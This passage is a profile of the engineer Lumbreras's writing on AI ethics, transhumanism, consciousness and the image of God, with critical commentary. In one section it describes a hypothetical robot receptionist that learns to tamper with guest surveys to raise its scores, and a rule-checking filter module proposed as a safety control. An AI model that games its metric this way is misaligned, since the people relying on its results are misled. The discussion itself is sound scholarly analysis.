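Lumbreras wants the Chair's research to focus on AI and integral ecology, where she thinks it can have the most social impact. On AI, she wants the Chair to study the effects on society and develop ethical guidance. It already ran a permanent public seminar called "Reflecting on AI". Integral ecology is a Catholic approach that treats environmental and social problems as one. She argues that the Chair is well placed to work on both subjects because its colleagues in the engineering school and the IIT understand the technology. Her own publications support this best on energy, although on the day she left ecology to Tatay.

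The rest of the programme is education. She promises more work in university courses and high schools, open online courses, and more translations of important books into Spanish. The following month, the Chair co-organized the university's international philosophy conference on AI, where Lumbreras spoke about basing AI ethics on values.

### Work with outside bodies

Her longest collaboration outside Spain concerns "credition", the process of believing. The term is modelled on "cognition" and "emotion". Researchers study how people form, keep and change beliefs, whether religious or not. Lumbreras spoke at congresses on credition in Graz, Austria, in 2019 and 2020, and in Düsseldorf in 2021. In the first talk she proposed to understand credition "from an engineering perspective", and the second was called "What AI is missing".

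She has written several related papers with Lluis Oviedo, a theologian at the Antonianum in Rome. "Belief networks as complex systems" came out in 2020, and "Can AI help us to understand belief?", with Andrea Vestrucci as lead author, in 2021. Hans-Ferdinand Angel of the University of Graz wrote a 2021 paper with Lumbreras and Oviedo on what sustainability indices leave out about people. Graz keeps her biographical note with the papers of its credition project's advisory board, which suggests she is a member. In May 2023 she gave a talk in Assisi on how conscious decisions about our beliefs can improve our wellbeing.

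Church bodies often ask her to explain AI. In June 2024 she spoke about human identity in the light of technology and AI at the Spanish bishops' conference's annual meeting with theologians, which that year was about transhumanism. She gave a talk with the same title to clergy in Mallorca that September. In *La identidad del Ser Humano a la Luz de la Tecnología*, a text on the same theme, Lumbreras (2024) opens with the 2022 Colorado art competition in which a picture made with an AI image generator won first prize for digital art. The example suits bishops because they need no technical knowledge to see why the prize was unsettling.

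Some of her audiences are secular. In June 2022 she spoke on the ethics of emerging technologies at a summit of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. AI and Faith, which she has advised since January 2025, lists her sector as technology.

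## What do the main publications on AI and human nature argue?

Most of what Lumbreras argues about AI is already in her 2020 book *Respuestas al transhumanismo* ("Answers to transhumanism"). According to a review by Medina Balguerías (2021), she spends the first two chapters explaining what transhumanists expect from technology and how they hope to enhance people's minds, bodies, morals, children and lifespans. In the other three, she criticises the movement under the headings of body, authenticity and meaning.

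### Body and meaning

Lumbreras argues that we *are* bodies, while she thinks transhumanists and much of society treat the body as something we have. She explains in her 2024 essay on human identity that this view would make the body an external possession we could alter at will, rather than an inseparable part of our identity. She still thinks a person is more than a body, and she treats emotion, thought and spirit as equally real and closely bound to it.

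Lumbreras argues mainly against "patternism", the view that a person's identity lies in the pattern of connections between neurons. If patternists are right, copying the pattern onto a computer would move the person there, which transhumanists call mind uploading. Lumbreras replies that the mind depends on the whole body. The gut's nervous system, for example, affects mood and decisions, and emotions are physical responses that shape how we think. She also fears that uploading could fail without anyone noticing. A program might imitate a particular person perfectly and feel nothing, and she imagines people uploading themselves one after another until nobody is left to experience anything.

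The evidence about the gut counts against copying the brain alone, but a patternist could propose simulating the gut and hormones too. The fear that an upload could fail unnoticed is harder to answer, because the copy's behaviour can't settle whether it has experiences. That uncertainty is a good reason to refuse an irreversible upload, though it doesn't prove that uploading is impossible.

Lumbreras also gives the body a spiritual role. She describes bodily events such as childbirth as "portals to transcendence" that can open a person to something beyond the material. Her example is oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds. It reaches very high levels during birth, and researchers have linked it to experiences of going beyond one's own limits. A materialist could accept this biology and still deny that the experiences reveal anything beyond the body.

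Lumbreras argues that only a conscious and free being can give meaning to its actions. Machines can look for the best way to reach a goal, but people have to choose the goals and decide which matter most. She adds that an action can have value apart from its product. Using two computers can sometimes halve the time a calculation takes, but a parent can't be duplicated to make playing with a child more efficient. She is happy for machines to take over tasks that people don't consider valuable, but people disagree about which tasks those are. Someone who has cared for a sick relative for years may welcome a robot that another family would find cold.

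The reviewers liked the book's tone and range. Piedra-Alegría (2020), in *Reseña del libro Respuestas al transhumanismo*, calls it a moderate critique that engages seriously with transhumanism instead of targeting its wildest ideas. Piedra-Alegría considers its account of an embodied spirituality both its main contribution and its most controversial part, and warns that old objections to introspection, the study of the mind by looking inward, may apply to a book that relies heavily on subjective experience. Medina Balguerías, who like Lumbreras works at Comillas, praises the book's clarity but expects philosophers and theologians to want deeper arguments, and recommends it mainly as an introduction. That assessment seems fair, judging by how briefly Lumbreras treats some of the same arguments in her later essays. The philosophy journal *Daimon* also published a review by Santamaría Pérez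 and Santamaría García (2021), titled *Respuestas al Transhumanismo*.

### Imitating and understanding

By "authenticity" Lumbreras means that something real lies behind an appearance. Her argument about AI, which she sets out most fully in the 2024 essay, has five steps:

1. A system can imitate understanding without having it.
2. AI systems do this. They manipulate symbols, but they have no experience and don't grasp what the symbols mean.
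3. Responsibility for a decision requires understanding and freedom.
4. AI systems therefore can't be responsible for decisions.
5. AI may therefore support moral decisions, but people must never delegate such decisions to it.

She illustrates the first step with a cockatoo that greets its owner with "I've missed you". A husband could say the same words and mean them, but the owner will assume that someone in the family trained the bird, not that it felt lonely and found the words to say so.

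The cockatoo shows that imitation is possible, but it helps less with the second step. It can't reply if its owner asks what it did all day, whereas a chatbot can keep the conversation going. Training doesn't prove that words are empty either, since parents train children to say "thank you" and the children come to mean it. The bird is also probably conscious, so it is an example of a conscious animal that doesn't understand its words. This leaves open whether something could understand without being conscious.

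Lumbreras also relies on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers convince people outside that they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concludes that following formal rules isn't enough for understanding, so running the right program doesn't by itself make a computer understand anything.

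Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, reply that the person is only one part of a system that includes the instructions and the notes. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, just as a brain can understand Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the instructions and still not understand a word. Functionalists respond that one head would then contain two systems, only one of which speaks English. Both sides are then relying mostly on intuition.

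In the 2024 essay, Lumbreras sides with Searle without discussing this reply. She adds that nobody has solved the "symbol grounding problem" of how symbols come to mean things in the world. But if we don't know how symbols acquire meaning, we should also be less certain that a machine's symbols have no meaning.

### Rules, goals and values

In the same essay, Lumbreras writes that AI algorithms manipulate symbols according to "preset rules". This fits early AI, when programmers wrote the rules. With a neural network, programmers choose the design, the data and the procedure that adjusts the connections, but nobody writes the rules that the network ends up using. This correction doesn't affect Searle's argument, because the person in the room understands no more Chinese if a machine wrote the instructions, but it weakens the essay's claim that the intentions of an AI's creators limit its decisions.

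In *The Limits of Machine Ethics* (2017), Lumbreras argues that a learning machine can develop its own strategy, but its goal comes from outside. She imagines a robot hotel receptionist whose goal is to raise guest survey scores. It might learn to please the guests or to tamper with the surveys, which no programmer intended.

The goal goes wrong because programmers must write it in what Javier Leach, one of the founders of the Chair, called a public language, in which every term, such as length, weight or profit, means the same to everyone. Justice and happiness belong to personal language, which also draws on subjective experience, and they lose some of their meaning when translated into public language. A robot that serves food can weigh the trays to make the portions equal without understanding justice.

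The paper classifies approaches to machine ethics by their aim, which is either to prevent harm (negative ethics) or to do the most good (positive ethics). It also classifies them by whether the values come from outside (top-down) or the machine develops them from experience (bottom-up). Lumbreras thinks that top-down rules against harm will always be necessary, and that positive goals are possible where a public language can express them. She rules out bottom-up values for current technology because they would require a subject who has experiences, and those who expect one to emerge, such as Ray Kurzweil, don't explain how.

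Modern language models complicate this because they learn about justice from vast amounts of human argument rather than from one programmer's definition. Lumbreras does consider a machine that learns from a judge's ratings of what is fair, but says that it learns to match the ratings without acquiring the concept of fairness. Children also learn fairness partly from other people's judgements, so the difference between the child and the machine must lie in the child's experience rather than in the source of the standard.

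Lumbreras proposes "filtered decision making" as a safety measure. The machine sends each intended action to a separate online module, which checks it against a set of rules. If the action passes, the machine carries it out. If not, it takes a safe default action and alerts the programmer. The module can't learn, so it can't drift, and one update changes the rules for every machine of that type. If a machine loses its connection to the module, it must stop.

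Stopping isn't always safe, for example for a car on a motorway. The module also has to detect forbidden actions. Collisions are fairly easy to define, but "discrimination", like "justice", loses some of its meaning in translation. Lumbreras accepts that defining the rules and predicting the consequences of actions would be hard.

### Delegation and the COMPAS case

The 2017 paper describes trading, caregiving and even military machines that act within rules, without a person approving each action. In the 2024 essay, Lumbreras says at one point that decisions can never be delegated to AI, but elsewhere she limits this to decisions that need moral judgement or a deep understanding of the context. The limited claim is more plausible, because the broad one would rule out airbags, which have to act before a person could.

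Even the limited version needs another premise. If a machine can't be responsible, somebody else must be, but the machine could still make the choice. A hospital could let a program rank patients for treatment and accept full responsibility for the results. To rule this out, Lumbreras would have to show that the person making a moral decision must also understand the particular case. There are good reasons to think so, since the program may miss something unusual about a patient, and the patient may be owed an explanation from someone who has considered their situation. But those reasons concern reliability and respect, and a machine's lack of consciousness isn't enough to establish them.

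Her main example of what can go wrong is COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates how likely American offenders are to reoffend. Lumbreras discusses its use in parole decisions, though it is best known for its use in sentencing. She says it gave Black prisoners higher risk scores than white prisoners regardless of their records, and blames unbalanced training data. The case is more contested than this. ProPublica journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high score. The developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, so people also have to choose which kind of fairness they want.

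COMPAS also only advised officials, who still made the decisions. Lumbreras recommends this arrangement, but it didn't prevent the harm she describes, so her proposals must rely largely on transparency to prevent it. She points out that people can find bias in a black box only by testing for it afterwards, and they may not think to test for a bias against, say, young Black people on low incomes. She recommends tools that show which variables influenced a neural network's decision, and simpler models such as the COVID-19 decision tree.

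Dorobantu and Wilks, in *Moral Orthoses*, agree that machine-learning algorithms are ethically inscrutable, but argue that people aren't very different. A judge's stated reasons, for example, may not be the real ones. Still, a prisoner can question those reasons and appeal, whereas a score that nobody can explain gives the prisoner much less to argue with.

### Are consciousness and intelligence independent?

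Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2022), in *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*, argue that solving problems is no sign of subjective experience. They define computational intelligence by how many of all possible computational problems a system can solve, weighted by difficulty. There are infinitely many such problems, so no test can measure this intelligence fully.

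Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras argue against Bertrand Russell, who held that we infer other people's thoughts by analogy: my thoughts cause my behaviour, and others behave like me, so they probably have thoughts too. They take this to mean that more intelligence makes consciousness more likely, and offer counterexamples. People with severe autism or Down's syndrome may score low on intelligence tests but are certainly conscious. A program can beat any human at chess without, they argue, experiencing anything. They also borrow a scene from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a huge crowd acts as the parts of a computer. The crowd could run any AI program, but Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras find it implausible that the crowd as a whole has a mind of its own. A functionalist could again answer that the whole system might have one.

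The paper then uses probability, writing C for consciousness, which is either present or absent, and I for computational intelligence. If the two are independent, p(C | I) = p(C), so knowing how intelligent something is does not change the probability that it is conscious. The paper assigns every human being a probability of consciousness of 1 and every current AI system 0. Within each group, intelligence then makes no difference to that probability, and the paper concludes that it makes none overall.

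This last step doesn't follow. Suppose 100 conscious people and 100 machines that aren't conscious take a test, and 10 of the people and 90 of the machines score highly. A high scorer then has a 10% chance of being conscious and a low scorer a 90% chance. The score is informative overall, even though it makes no difference within either group. The examples of disabled people support only the narrower conclusion that a being can be conscious without scoring well. The claim about machines rests on the assumption that they aren't conscious.

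Even if intelligence is not evidence of consciousness, other behaviour could be under Lumbreras's "criterion of emergence", which counts signs of consciousness only if they appear spontaneously, without anyone having trained the system to show them. She says explicitly that this doesn't rule out artificial consciousness. But the criterion conflicts with the 2022 paper, which starts from a probability of exactly zero that no evidence can raise. The zero is also hard to justify, since the paper also says that science has no clue about consciousness in systems without a brain or nervous system.

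The paper's moral concern is that if rights depended on problem-solving, a machine might have a better claim to them than a disabled person. Denying that rights depend on problem-solving is enough to avoid that conclusion, without any claim about independence.

Recent gains in AI capability don't affect the claim about consciousness, because a system could in principle have these capabilities without experiencing anything. They do challenge claims about understanding. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras hold that understanding requires experience, and by that definition no performance could show that a system understands. But in everyday use, we also judge understanding by whether someone can explain an idea, apply it to a new case and notice their own mistakes. AI systems do all three far better than they did in 2022. Saying that they don't understand is now mostly a claim about their inner life,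 and it doesn't help much in predicting which tasks they will fail.

### The image of God

Theologians traditionally located the Imago Dei, the image of God in human beings, in reason. In the 2024 essay, Lumbreras observes that machines now do much of what once seemed to require human reason, such as playing chess and writing texts. She instead emphasises inner life and the capacity for relationships. She also discusses a third reading, in which people are God's representatives and caretakers in the world. She thinks AI could help them in that role, for instance by improving medical diagnosis.

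Lumbreras sees no sign that AI will develop an inner life or authentic relationships. If it did, she concedes, machines might share the Imago Dei "in a lesser or mediated degree". "Mediated" makes sense because people would have made the machines, but "lesser" needs more explanation. If the image lies in inner life and relationships, a machine with both would seem to have it fully, and Lumbreras herself wonders whether such machines might surpass us in spiritual relationships.

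In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Christian Anthropology*, Komuda, Oviedo and Lumbreras Sancho (2024) consider AI's wider effect on Christian ideas of the human being. They argue that we can't think of people as isolated and self-made, because people depend on their social and technical surroundings. This view fits well with an image of God based on relationships, but it makes it harder to draw a sharp line between human beings and their tools.

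### The 2026 ethics volume

Amo Usanos, Lumbreras Sancho and Navarro Mendizábal directed *Ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a collection of 23 chapters on subjects from privacy to war. Lumbreras co-wrote four of them:

- chapter 1, on the technology behind AI, with Álvaro López
- chapter 2, on its philosophical foundations, with Rafael Amo Usanos
- chapter 5, on the transparency of algorithms and responsibility for them, with Francesc Torralba
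- chapter 22, on spirituality and spiritual accompaniment, with Berta Ruiz

In chapter 2, Amo Usanos and Lumbreras argue that AI rests on functionalism. They say that neither early "symbolic" AI, which started from rules, nor neural networks, which find patterns in data, deals with what a mental state is about or how it feels. They add that neural networks can't learn in the full sense because they only generalise from examples, whereas people also guess at the best explanation of a surprising fact. Newer systems, which can propose and test explanations, challenge this claim more than most. The chapter itself describes methods that can sometimes identify causes from data, given the right assumptions.

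The two authors adopt four principles from medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They translate these into five technical requirements: explainability, privacy and autonomy, robustness, fairness, and sustainability. They also compare filtered decision making to the written principles behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but the resemblance is looser than they suggest. Anthropic used the principles mainly in training, when a model criticised and revised its own answers. Lumbreras's filter is a separate module that can't learn and checks each action as it happens.

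The chapter extends the argument against delegation with a distinction from *Antiqua et nova*, a 2025 Vatican document, between choosing, which AI can do, and deciding, which it can't. Choosing means using supplied facts and aims to weigh plans and carry one out. Deciding also requires beliefs, moral emotions, free will and the ability to reflect on one's reasons. Amo Usanos and Lumbreras say that even "strong" AI couldn't decide, because it would lack feeling and will. But they earlier define strong AI as an artificial mind like ours in every respect, including experience. A machine that fitted this definition would have feeling and will, so they would need to weaken either the definition or the conclusion.

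They also consider whether people could owe anything to an AI system. They describe an open letter from February 2025, signed by more than a hundred people, that called for research and safeguards in case conscious AI systems could suffer. The criterion of emergence would be hard to apply here, because language models learn from texts full of human feelings and may claim to suffer even though nobody set this as a goal. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it suffers is no more reliable than a claim that it does.
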